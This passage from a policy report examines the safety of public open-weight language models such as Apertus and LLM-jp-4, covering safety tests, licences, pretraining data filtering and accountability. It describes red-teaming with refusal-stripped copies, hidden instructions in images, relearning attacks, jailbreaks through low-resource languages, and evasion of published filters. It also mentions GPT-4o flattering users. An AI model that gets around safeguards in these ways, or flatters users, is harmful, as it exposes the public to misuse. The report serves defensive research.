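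Apertus 1.5 also accepts images, which can contain harmful requests. On MM-Safety, which tests how models respond to such requests, the larger Apertus model responded safely 71.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B and 42.1% for Mistral's Pixtral.

On WMDP, the finished models answered 53.4% (8B) and 56.9% (70B) of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The models clearly contain some hazardous scientific knowledge, as expected given the unfiltered technical text in their training data. But the questions test textbook knowledge, so a good score doesn't mean that a model could guide someone through making a weapon.

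The team's overall development score is a plain average of 37 tests, and it treats WMDP like any other test of knowledge. The published averages match the individual test scores only if a higher WMDP score counts as an improvement. A developer that compares training recipes by this average would therefore slightly favour the one that taught the model more about weapons.

### Japan's single safety test

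Liu and colleagues tested LLM-jp-4 on 336 questions from AnswerCarefully, the Japanese collection that also supplied much of the models' safety training data. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. With a medium amount of reasoning, the larger LLM-jp-4 model scored 3.70 and the smaller one 3.69. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 3.55, and GPT-5.4 itself scored 4.43.

LLM-jp-4 had an advantage over gpt-oss-20b because it had trained on other questions from the same collection. The team kept the training and test questions separate, so the result isn't contaminated, but it reflects how well the model learned this style of careful answer more than how it handles unfamiliar harms. An average grade can also hide the worst answers, since a model that gives 300 excellent answers and 36 dangerous ones could score higher than one that gives adequate answers throughout.

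Both LLM-jp-4 models scored slightly lower, by about 0.1, when they reasoned less, so whoever runs the model affects its safety by choosing how much it reasons.

### Gaps between languages

Hernández-Cano and colleagues used LinguaSafe to compare the safety of the first Apertus across languages. The test covers five kinds of harm in 12 languages and gives more weight to severe harms. Lower scores are better. Averaged over the five kinds, the 70B model's scores range from 46.6 in Bengali to 48.9 in Thai, and English is nearly the worst at 48.8. The 8B model's scores range from 49.4 in Chinese to 53.1 in Hungarian and Serbian.

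These differences are surprisingly small, given how much more safety data exists in English. But the team tested whether the model could pick out unsafe prompts from a list, and a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it.

Testers manually checked Apertus 1.5 in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which they chose because it has relatively little training data and a different alphabet. In Serbian, the models refused requests about weapons less often and didn't consistently warn users about harmful health advice. They also tended to accept the premise of a question about a nonexistent lawsuit, which they nearly always rejected in the other languages. However, the first 70B model had done slightly better in Serbian than in English on LinguaSafe. The Apertus models probably also have weaknesses in the many other less-resourced languages that nobody has tested.

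The tools for detecting harm are also less reliable outside English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a threatening Portuguese dialogue translated into English. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag the Portuguese, but it gave the translation a violence score about 0.9 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. An automated test would have attributed the violence to the model, even though it was already in the original.

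Apertus 1.5 has wider automated test coverage. The swiss-ai model card lists MultiJail, and the technical report also lists a red-teaming set in eight languages and a toxicity test in seven. These tests still cover far fewer languages than the 149 in the first version's post-training data.

### Manual tests for weapons, medical advice and disinformation

Standard tests cover known problems, so the Swiss team also tests its models by hand. For the first Apertus, testers used a jailbroken copy to see what information the model could provide when it didn't refuse. They asked how to make chemical and other indiscriminate weapons at home. The answers included ingredients that would alarm a layperson, but the instructions were never complete or specific enough to be more useful than other sources that are quick to find.

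The testers also gave the model procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked what the procedures would produce. The model gave general safety warnings but never identified any of the products as a weapon. This is reassuring because it suggests the model could teach an attacker little, but it also means the model couldn't have refused such a request on the basis of the chemistry.

To test for medical disinformation, the team asked leading questions that assumed a harmful remedy worked, such as how to use bleach against a virus. Apertus usually avoided confirming such claims, but did so less reliably in languages with little training data. The team judged it better than other open-weight models but wanted future tests to be more systematic.

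To test for influence operations, the team had the model write disinformation in less common languages. Common AI-text detectors consistently flagged the output, and in some languages a native speaker could recognize it without a detector, so the team considered the risk sufficiently reduced. That conclusion is too generous, because people don't run social media posts through a detector before believing them, and a post can be persuasive even if software can identify it as machine-written.

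Hernández-Cano and colleagues found room for improvement in these tests but nothing that justified delaying the release.

The testing process became more formal with Apertus 1.5. The team tests every release candidate, and its safety and security lead recommends for or against release. To assess misuse by malicious users, testers examine both the candidate and a copy altered so that it no longer refuses requests. The altered copies again produced weapons recipes that looked realistic but lacked the necessary detail and contained nothing beyond what is available on the web. In the cases examined, they gave no useful military information. The candidates ignored instructions hidden in images, including white text on a white background.

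The weapons test left out biological and nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues argue that an amateur couldn't make either at home, because of the equipment and materials required, and that such tests matter mainly for the most capable models. Their argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, but for biological weapons they assume the attacker has no laboratory, and a person with access to one might benefit most from a model's advice. WMDP covers some of the relevant knowledge, but it can't replace a test of how much a model helps in practice.

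Several release decisions relied on comparisons with other models. For instance, the Apertus 1.5 team decided to release the model despite its weakness on Serbian health questions because it still did better than other widely used open-weight models. This reasoning has merit, since a malicious user gains little from a model that is no more helpful than one already online, but it lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone else. Özcan and colleagues point out that developers have no common standard for when to release weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

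### Testing by governments and other outsiders

The Swiss team gave three outside organisations early access to Apertus 1.5. Spiez Laboratory, which belongs to the Federal Office for Civil Protection, was to evaluate the model's knowledge of chemical, biological and similar weapons. The defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus was to look at overall risk, and the security company Orange Cyberdefense was to look at hacking.

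Orange Cyberdefense found that the model was of limited use for attacks, and much less useful than other common open-weight models. The model also couldn't follow a fixed output format reliably enough for an attacker to automate an operation. This weakness at agentic work makes it safer for now, but future versions will presumably lose that protection as they get better at using tools.

Xu and colleagues don't report the two government bodies' findings from the manual tests separately, so outsiders know that government experts had access but not what they concluded. By contrast, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its findings on DeepSeek's models, even though DeepSeek is based in a rival country and had less reason to welcome the findings. Liu and colleagues' evaluation of LLM-jp-4 describes no test by Japan's AI safety institute.

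It is still worth giving a government laboratory early access to a model, because its staff can judge a weapons recipe with knowledge that a university team lacks and can work with material that nobody should publish. A short public statement of what they tested and whether they objected would be very useful and wouldn't reveal anything dangerous.

### Testing the worst case

Removing a model's refusals exposes its existing capabilities, but anyone with the weights can also train it to add new ones. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested for this by training a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a skilled and well-funded attacker might. The copy stayed below OpenAI's own threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

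OpenAI later applied a milder version of the same thinking to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models for classifying content. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* advises against using the models as chatbots, but OpenAI tested them as chatbots because people who download them can use them however they like.

The manual tests of Apertus covered copies without refusals but, unlike the gpt-oss study, not copies trained further on dangerous material. The gpt-oss result makes this omission less worrying for small public models. LLM-jp-4, for example, scores well below even the smaller gpt-oss-20b on difficult science questions in English, so an attacker would do better to start from gpt-oss, which is just as easy to download.

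This argument holds only while public models are weaker than those companies have already released. South Korea's A.X K1 already has more than four times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. A public model that matched the best released models would need its own worst-case test, because attackers could no longer download a better one.

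## What do the licences allow and forbid?

Once a model is released, legal terms are the developer's main formal control over how people use it. Copyright law normally forbids copying someone's work without permission. A licence gives that permission, usually with conditions. A *permissive* licence lets people use, change, sell and republish the work for any purpose as long as they keep the credits. Some developers add an *acceptable use policy*, a separate set of rules that users must accept.

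Public developers use four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | What a user has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence alone | LLM-jp-4, Prelude 9B, TildeOpen | Keeping the credits and marking changes |
| Permissive licence plus a use policy | Apertus 1.5 | The licence and the policy, before downloading |
| Terms inherited from a company | Llama-based versions of SEA-LION | The company's licence and its list of forbidden uses |
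| Access on conditions | Soofi S in its beta phase | Conditions set by the project, before downloading |

Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 43 government projects that, by January 2026, had released their weights or promised to. Of these, 26 (60%) used permissive terms and 11 attached restrictions, such as requiring attribution or banning commercial use. The other six had not released anything yet.

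The line between permissive and restricted licences is blurry because nearly all permissive licences require some form of attribution. Counting licences can also miss conditions set outside the licence. For example, the OSAI Index lists the first Apertus under Apache 2.0, an approved open-source licence, and doesn't mention the model's use policy.

### A permissive licence and nothing else

Japan's LLM-jp-4 and OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. It permanently allows anyone to run, modify and sell the model without paying a fee. People who pass the model on must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also covers any of the developers' patents that the model needs, and it disclaims the developers' liability for damage.

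*TildeOpen-30b* lists a different licence, CC-BY-4.0, which Creative Commons designed mainly for texts and images. Users must credit Tilde and indicate their changes. The licence grants no patent rights, which might matter to a company, but it places equally few restrictions on how people use the model.

None of these models' licences forbids harmful uses. TildeOpen has also had no safety training, so only ordinary law restricts someone who wants to mass-produce Latvian propaganda with it.

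Liu and colleagues defend the choice of Apache 2.0 for LLM-jp-4. They doubt that a licence can stop misuse, because people who intend harm may ignore it. Careful users have to work out whether a vague prohibition covers their project, and some will give up on useful research. Custom licences also cost money to review, whereas most companies' lawyers already know Apache 2.0.

The team separates what the licence permits from what users ought to do. It expects users to avoid defamation and human rights violations, to involve experts in professional judgements, and to check the model's output before relying on it. Users are obliged to meet these expectations only where the law already requires it.

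The argument is persuasive about criminals, because if the police don't deter them, a licence won't either. It is weaker for established companies and public bodies, which employ people to read licences and usually follow them. A ban in the licence could stop such an organisation from doing something harmful but legal, such as screening tenants with a model that was never tested for it.

### BLOOM's forbidden uses

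BLOOM, an earlier public model with 176 billion parameters, took the opposite approach. Its weights came out in July 2022 under a new type of licence, the Responsible AI License (RAIL). More than a thousand researchers had worked on it through BigScience, a collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face, and they trained it on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay.

BLOOM's licence permitted free use, including commercial use, for all but 13 purposes. Users could not, for instance, harass people, impersonate them, give medical advice, or publish the model's text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. They also could not use the model's output in law enforcement or asylum procedures. Anyone who passed on BLOOM, or a model derived from it, had to impose the same bans on the next user.

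The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, doesn't accept terms that forbid particular uses. Its definition of open-source software has long ruled out restrictions on fields of use, and its definition of open-source AI requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. If every developer banned a different set of uses, someone who combined five components would have to obey five lists, and developers would be deciding which lawful activities their software could be used for.

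Supporters of responsible-use licences argue that a language model is less predictable than ordinary software and that its developers know its weaknesses best. The BLOOM team, for example, had good reason to think its model was unfit for medical advice. A licence term forbidding that use gives the developer legal grounds to act against a clinic that ignores it, whereas a warning in the documentation has no legal force.

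The value of a licence's restrictions depends largely on what the law already covers. Where a legislature has regulated medical software or police use of AI, a licence adds little. Where it hasn't, the licence may be the only rule, although a group of researchers wrote it without a parliamentary vote.

Restrictions on use spread after BLOOM, mainly outside the public sector. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion under a similar licence, and Meta and Google attached their own lists of forbidden uses to Llama and Gemma. Public developers that train from scratch have often chosen standard licences instead. BLOOM's terms may be a particularly poor fit for sovereign models, because a government's intended users would include courts, police forces, immigration offices and hospitals.

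European funding rules could widen the gap. In *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), Mitchell Baker, co-founder of the Mozilla project, proposes that the EU fund only open-source AI projects that meet at least the OSI's definition, and give more funding and computing time to projects that are more open than that. Models whose licences restrict use would not qualify, including a new BLOOM under the old licence or a national model that carries Meta's list of forbidden uses.

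### What Apertus users agree to

The Swiss team chose Apache 2.0 and added a use policy. The policy for the first version, the *Apertus LLM Acceptable Use Policy* of September 2025, is only a few sentences long. It deals with legal claims and personal data and, despite its name, doesn't list any forbidden uses.

Its most important term is an *indemnity*. Users agree to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If a company's chatbot, built on Apertus, invented a criminal record for a real person who then sued ETH Zurich, the indemnity would require the company to defend the university and cover its losses. The liability disclaimer in Apache 2.0 wouldn't settle this case, because the person suing never accepted the licence.

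Two public universities have good reason to want this protection, since they earn nothing from a download and would pay any damages out of public funds. But the policy doesn't cap what a user might owe. A school that installs the model probably wouldn't realise it had agreed to this, whereas a large company's lawyers would notice and perhaps object.

The policy also makes users independently responsible for the personal data they process. The institutes promised them a file of hashes for removing personal data from the model's output. Hashes would let a deployer recognise a name without receiving a readable list of everyone who had asked for deletion, although anyone could still uncover some names by hashing a long list of them and looking for matches. The policy strongly advised users to download the file every six months, but according to the model card, none was available yet.

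Apertus 1.5 has its own policy document, and its model card now has instructions to replace the weights, rather than the filter, every six months. The download form used to collect users' names, countries and affiliations and record their approximate locations. According to swiss-ai, users of version 1.5 now share their email address and username and confirm that they accept both Apache 2.0 and the policy.

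Xu and colleagues say this *gate* is meant to record who agreed to the policy and to let the team send updates to deployers. The updates may do more for safety than the policy itself. If someone discovers a serious flaw in Apertus, the nearest equivalent to a product recall is an email to everyone who downloaded it.

### Copies that leave the policy behind

The gate applies only to people who download the model from the official page. Apache 2.0 allows anyone to republish the weights elsewhere, and several people have done so, handling the policy in different ways.

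Users must accept the same licence and policy to access andreasmartin's *apertus-v1.5-8b-text*, a text-only conversion of Apertus 1.5. Its page lists the changes, as Apache 2.0 requires. The page for onprem-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B -- FP8*, a compressed version, credits the Swiss team and names Apache 2.0 but doesn't mention the policy. The user adamo1139 reposted the first version of Apertus as *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated* to remove what the page calls a "privacy-violating gating mechanism", though the page still reprints the policy.

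One user in *Apertus: Swiss Open Source LLM*, a thread on the OSI's public forum, reasons that a person who accepts the policy, downloads the first version of the model and republishes it unchanged under Apache 2.0 may remain bound by the policy, but that people who download that copy need to comply only with Apache 2.0. This is not an OSI ruling, but it follows from the two documents, because Apache 2.0 gives permission to everyone who receives the weights, while the policy is an agreement between the universities and the people who accept it.

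The universities could object that the first version's policy applies to anyone who uses the model, whether or not they clicked a button to accept it. Courts tend to ask whether a person had a fair chance to see the terms, so this argument might work against someone who downloaded the ungated copy from a page that includes the policy. It would be much harder to make against someone who got the model from a source that mentioned only Apache 2.0.

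BLOOM's licence dealt with this problem by requiring each user to pass the restrictions on. The first Apertus policy contains no such requirement. Adding one would remove a freedom that Apache 2.0 grants, and the model would no longer be open source by the OSI's definition. Another forum post suggests that the indemnity may already count as an additional restriction. Such terms could also affect whether a model qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions.

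OpenAI avoided most of this difficulty with gpt-oss, whose use policy only requires users to obey the law. The forum user who mentions the policy considers even this requirement unnecessary, since the law applies anyway.

The copies of Apertus have few users so far. Their pages showed between 13 and 144 downloads in the previous month. The gap in the policy would matter more if a popular app or a large cloud service distributed a copy without the policy.

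### Rules that come with a company's model

Projects that adapt an existing model have less freedom to choose their licence terms. Chavez found that they generally release their versions under the licence of the model they started from. Bulgaria's BgGPT, for example, started from a Mistral model. Singapore's SEA-LION has used several base models, so its terms can change from one version to the next. A version built on Llama comes with Meta's conditions, while one built on a model under Apache 2.0 can be as permissively licensed as LLM-jp-4.

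Meta forbids some uses of its models and also sets other conditions. Liu and colleagues point out that the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 licences include naming requirements, which also apply to released models trained on Llama's output. Companies whose products have more than a certain number of users need a separate licence from Meta.

A model's licence terms can apply to people who have never dealt with its developer. DeepCloud, a Swiss company, runs Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on its own servers as part of its online services. *Nutzungsbestimmungen der KI-Modell-Anbieter* (2026), DeepCloud's terms for these models, requires customers to follow Google's list of prohibited uses when they use Gemma, and Meta's licence and use policy when they use Llama. Google's list applies even though DeepCloud has trained its Gemma model further. For Qwen, customers only have to follow DeepCloud's general rules,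 which forbid uses such as unlawful surveillance and deliberate deception.

The Chinese company's model comes with the fewest conditions here, while the American companies' models carry rules that a Swiss customer had no say in. Similarly, a government that adapts Llama can run the model on its own machines without Meta's help, but Meta set the terms on which its citizens may use it. This weakens the claim that open weights alone make a model sovereign, although a government that objects to the terms can switch to a base model with a permissive licence.

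### Soofi S and access on request

A project can describe a model as open before everyone can freely download it, as Germany's Soofi S project has done. In their technical report, Droste and colleagues promise to release the model under "highly permissive, open-access terms". The online version of the report adds that the model's pages are gated during a beta phase, so users must first accept access conditions. The team intends to remove the gate after the beta.

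On its *Soofi* page, Fraunhofer IIS, one of the consortium's research institutes, describes a test phase with industry partners. The developers would take feedback from the open-source community only after that phase, and the institute promised to notify interested people when the model was released.

The chat version had less settled terms. *Soofi S Instruct Preview*, the model's page on the hosting company FriendliAI's site, restricts it to research and development. The page lists the licence as "Other" and notes that the licence section on the official page had not been filled in. A missing licence is worse for a careful user than a strict one, because copyright law gives no general permission to copy or modify a work without a licence. A German manufacturer that wanted to use the preview would have had no licence for its lawyers to review.

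A limited test phase makes sense because developers can still fix problems or withdraw a model while only a few partners have it. Testing for misuse during this phase would make it a better safeguard, but the Soofi report describes no safety tests. The developers plan to make the model fully open, but that label is premature while access is restricted.

### Who can enforce the terms

Companies that run their own models can enforce rules fairly easily. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* forbids users from spreading false information about science or elections and from giving medical, legal or financial advice without proper qualifications. Mistral can suspend people who break these rules, which works for its online services because users depend on Mistral's servers.

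When someone breaks the licence of a downloaded model, the developer has no account to suspend. It first has to find out about the breach, which is difficult if the model runs on a private machine and its text carries no trace of its origin. It then has to prove which model produced the text and go to court, possibly in another country.

The licences' legal basis is also uncertain, because an algorithm sets a model's weights and they may not count as a human creation that copyright protects. If they don't, nobody needs a licence to copy them, and the developer can rely only on agreements with the people who accepted its terms. Someone who passed on BLOOM's weights without its restrictions might then be in breach of contract. But people who later downloaded that copy would not have agreed to the restrictions and so would not be bound by them.

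Meta's experience with Llama shows how hard it is to enforce a licence's restrictions once the weights are public. Llama's use policy forbids military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta said this was unauthorised and violated its policy, but it could not take the weights back. A few days later, Meta made an exception to its ban and announced that it was making Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors.

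Hosting companies are better placed to enforce rules because they can cut off customers' access. DeepCloud can do this for the models on its servers, and so can any company that offers Apertus as a service. A public developer that wants to forbid certain uses would therefore do better to put those rules into its agreements with the largest hosts than into a policy for everyone who downloads the weights. The agreements would not cover private copies, but they would cover the many people who use the model only through someone else's website.

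## Which safeguards last once the weights are public?

Once people run a model on their own machines, the developer can't change those copies, so it can rely only on safeguards built into the weights before release.

### Why a release can't be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could take down the official page, but every existing copy would keep working.

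Makers of ordinary software can usually repair copies they no longer control. A typical patch changes a few lines of code and arrives through an automatic update. Zingg and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for language models. Quick repairs by further training are unreliable and sometimes only hide the fault, so a dependable fix may require retraining the model from scratch. There is no established update channel, and someone who runs a model offline may never hear of a fix. Many users have also changed their copies. A hospital that had finetuned Apertus on its own documents would have to repeat that work on the new weights and test the result again.

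Even a perfect fix to a released model would not stop deliberate misuse, because attackers will keep the old version. Updating a web browser protects the person who installs the update, but the victims of a weapon made with a model's help may never have used the model, and they face the same danger however many responsible users update. A fix can help against instructions hidden in a web page, because there the user is the victim and has good reason to install the fix.

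Copies with their safeguards deliberately removed are also common. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel count thousands of them on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

A developer can at least delay publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. It can first offer the model through a hosted service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights weeks or months later. Casper and colleagues list such staged releases among the methods that need more research. A public developer could withdraw a version from all users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, only during the hosted period.

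### Refusals, guardrails and use policies

Further training can undo a model's refusals, so they offer little protection against a determined attacker who has the weights. Xu and colleagues accept this and describe the Apertus models' limited capabilities as the main defence against malicious use. Refusals are still worth training because they last in unaltered copies, such as one a school installs for its pupils.

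A guardrail on a hosted service protects everyone who uses that service, and the host can improve it at any time. It has no effect on a downloaded copy, because whoever runs the copy decides whether to filter its output. Developers can publish a filter along with the weights, which helps careful deployers, but they can't make anyone use it.

Use policies last only as legal claims against people who accepted them, and they don't limit what the weights can do.

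### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know little about the biology most relevant to weapons but to be just as capable at everything else.

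Their filter has two stages. A simple program first searches for words from a blocklist, which a Llama model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these words to need further checking. A small classifier then screens the rest and removes those it labels dangerous. The researchers also tried a stricter version without the classifier, which removed every document the blocklist flagged, or 8.4% of the total.

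Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The share should be smaller for larger models, because the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

filtering compute ≈ constant × tokens

A 70-billion-parameter model needs about ten times as much training compute as a 6.9-billion-parameter model for the same text, so the classifier's share would fall to roughly 0.83% × 6.9 / 70 = 0.08%. The extra compute is therefore a poor reason for a public developer not to filter. Losing useful text is a better reason, since the researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and many of the discarded documents were harmless.

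The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about dangerous biology that offered no answers to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance. Such questions were worth including because the researchers found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. That shortcut also makes Apertus 1.5's WMDP scores, which are in the fifties, less alarming.

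To test whether the effect would last, the researchers trained the models further on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best post-training methods withstood. One such method, *circuit breaking*, disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Even further training on harmless, unrelated text soon weakened it, while the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge after such training.

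The 10,000-step attack took little computation in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computation, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000. But they also say that nobody knows how the effort of assembling such text relates to the damage it can do.

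### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use dangerous text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary, so a model connected to a search engine could use what it finds. The researchers reply that a person with a search engine could read the same paper without the model, but the model could still help by explaining a difficult paper clearly. Adding circuit breaking to filtering reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood every combined attack.

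Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. To explain a laboratory technique, a model needs particular facts that appear in few documents, but it can be abusive without any special knowledge. Studies also found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. Apertus's filters remove toxic text and personal data, which may improve the model's ordinary output, but they are not the kind of filter that *Deep Ignorance* found to be durable.

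Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, add that the results depend on how the developer filters. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering is hard for computer security because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Multiple languages also make filtering harder, which is a serious problem for public developers. A blocklist of English terms, for example, won't catch a Polish or Japanese paper.

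### Newer methods

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text along with dangerous passages. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and train the model to be bad at the unwanted subject while it learns everything else. Jaggi is one of the leaders of Apertus. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

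ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L is the prediction error on the text, η sets the size of the step and c makes the suppression steps larger. The first step makes the model better at predicting the text, and the second makes it worse.

The researchers then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as a model trained on everything. These are the results for their largest model, which has about one billion parameters:

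| Method | Medical text needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at one billion, with little effect on general ability. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text, so an attacker with suitable text would not need much of it.

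That figure looks far worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about their content. Nobody has yet tested suppression on a model as large as the 70-billion-parameter Apertus or on weapons-related knowledge. Of the safeguards discussed here, only removing knowledge during pretraining has good evidence of lasting after outsiders obtain the weights, and even that evidence is about making the knowledge slower and harder to recover.

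### Does publishing data and code help attackers?

Developers of fully open models also publish the training data and code, which Zingg and colleagues argue can make attacks easier. Models are often easier to jailbreak in languages that make up little of their training data, probably because they have learned those languages well enough to answer a request but not well enough to detect that it is harmful. Anyone can search open training data to find out which languages these are. Publishing the data filters is also risky, because someone who knows how a filter works can write poisoned text that passes it and wait for the developer to collect it for the next model.

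The first of these risks seems small. Attackers can find a model's weak languages by trying them, and those who have the weights don't need a jailbreak. The information mainly helps attackers target hosted versions, whose operators can respond. Filter evasion is more serious because it undermines the most durable safeguard and would harm every user of the next version.

Defenders and auditors learn the same things, however. If outsiders can see that a language has little safety data, they can supply more, and studies show that this reduces the weakness. If they can read a filter, they can report what it misses. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that much of what researchers know about attacks on language models comes from work on open weights, and that companies have used that knowledge to protect closed models too. They nevertheless think attackers gain more, because a developer can't repair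 copies already in circulation. This argument is strong for flaws in released weights but weaker for data and filters, which the developer can correct before training the next model.

Developers can also withhold the few items that would help attackers most. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but not the text they had filtered out, which would have been a ready-made set of documents on dangerous biology. Xu and colleagues keep the exact criteria for their manual weapons tests private for the same reason.

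### The marginal-risk argument

How much any of this matters depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. The *marginal risk* of a release is the harm it adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

OpenAI relied on this comparison when it released gpt-oss in 2025, testing the model against three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. Its researchers explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that they gave the comparison more weight than in earlier releases because they could do so little after publication. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and the DeepSeek and Kimi models did about as well.

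The argument looks even stronger for a mid-sized public model such as the larger Apertus 1.5, which is far smaller than China's Kimi K3. An attacker who can choose freely will take the more capable model, so withholding Apertus would hardly hinder them. The Chinese models will stay available, because nobody can recall them either.

But Kimi K3 needs a great deal of expensive hardware, so an attacker who wants to work privately on a single machine has to choose among smaller models. In Xu and colleagues' safety comparison, both Apertus models answered more of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly than a small Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the larger one by about 11 percentage points. A multiple-choice test is weak evidence of real danger, but the result shows that developers need to make the comparison rather than assume its outcome. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*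 (2026) concludes that most current evaluations don't make it systematically.

The argument also fails if a public model is better than its rivals at what an attacker needs. Many public developers aim to build the best models for languages that large companies neglect. A model that writes unusually good Latvian could increase the risk of fraud and propaganda in Latvia even if it is mediocre at chemistry, so developers should compare models separately for each kind of misuse.

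Comparisons also go out of date, because users may finetune a model or give it new tools after its release. Petropoulos and colleagues object that the standard "no worse than existing models" shifts as new models are released. If each of ten successive releases is 3% more useful to attackers than the one before, every step looks negligible, but the tenth is 34% more useful than the starting point (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). This objection applies mainly to developers of the most capable models, since releasing a model well below the best doesn't raise the level of risk that the next release is compared against.

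A weaker public model could become more dangerous than its stronger rivals. If the companies behind the strongest open-weight models began to filter weapons-related biology out of their training data effectively, an unfiltered public model might contain information that newer, more capable models lack. Older unfiltered models would still be available, but they would fall further behind in other respects. A public developer that treats its model's lower capability as a safeguard is therefore also assuming that those companies won't become more careful.

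## Who is accountable when someone else builds on the model?

Once the weights are public, people the developer doesn't know make most of the decisions about them. For example, the Canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, has a translation service built on Apertus. One company adapts the model, a computer centre runs it, and an office relies on its output when dealing with the public.

### One mistranslated letter

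Ticino's staff translate between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages, and many of the documents are confidential. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, staff may use online tools such as DeepL, but sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. The canton's computer centre, CSI, therefore installed a translation tool in its own data centre. The company Artificialy built the tool by finetuning the 8-billion-parameter version of the first Apertus on translation data, which raised the model's score on the company's own benchmark from 90% to 94%. About 100 employees were to test the tool before other staff got it.

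Suppose the tool drops the word "not" from a Ukrainian resident's letter about a residence permit, and an official refuses the permit as a result. The official is unlikely to notice the error, since someone who reads Ukrainian wouldn't need the tool. The resident knows what the letter said but may never see the translation.

| Link | In Ticino | Who can detect the fault | Who can fix it | Who is answerable |
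|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | The team, if someone reports it | The team, but only in a later release | Hardly anyone, as the licence disclaims liability |
| Download site | Hugging Face | Nobody | Nobody; it can only remove the page | Probably nobody |
| Adapter | Artificialy | Its engineers, by testing | Its engineers, by retraining | Artificialy, to the canton, depending on their contract |
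| Host | CSI | Its staff, if users complain | Its staff can switch the tool off | The canton |
| Deployer | The permit office | An official who knows both languages | The office can correct its decision | The canton, to the resident |

Artificialy can find the cause by giving the same letter to the original Apertus. If only the finetuned version drops the word, the finetuning probably caused the error. If both versions drop it, the Apertus team could improve the model's Ukrainian, but Ticino would benefit only after Artificialy repeated its finetuning and tests on the new weights.

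Swiss cantons are generally liable for damage their officials unlawfully cause, so the resident would appeal against the decision or claim against the canton. That seems fair, because the canton, not the resident, chose the tool. The link between the canton and the developers is weaker. EPFL reports that the testers' feedback will be used to improve the tool, but describes no arrangement for passing faults on to the Apertus team.

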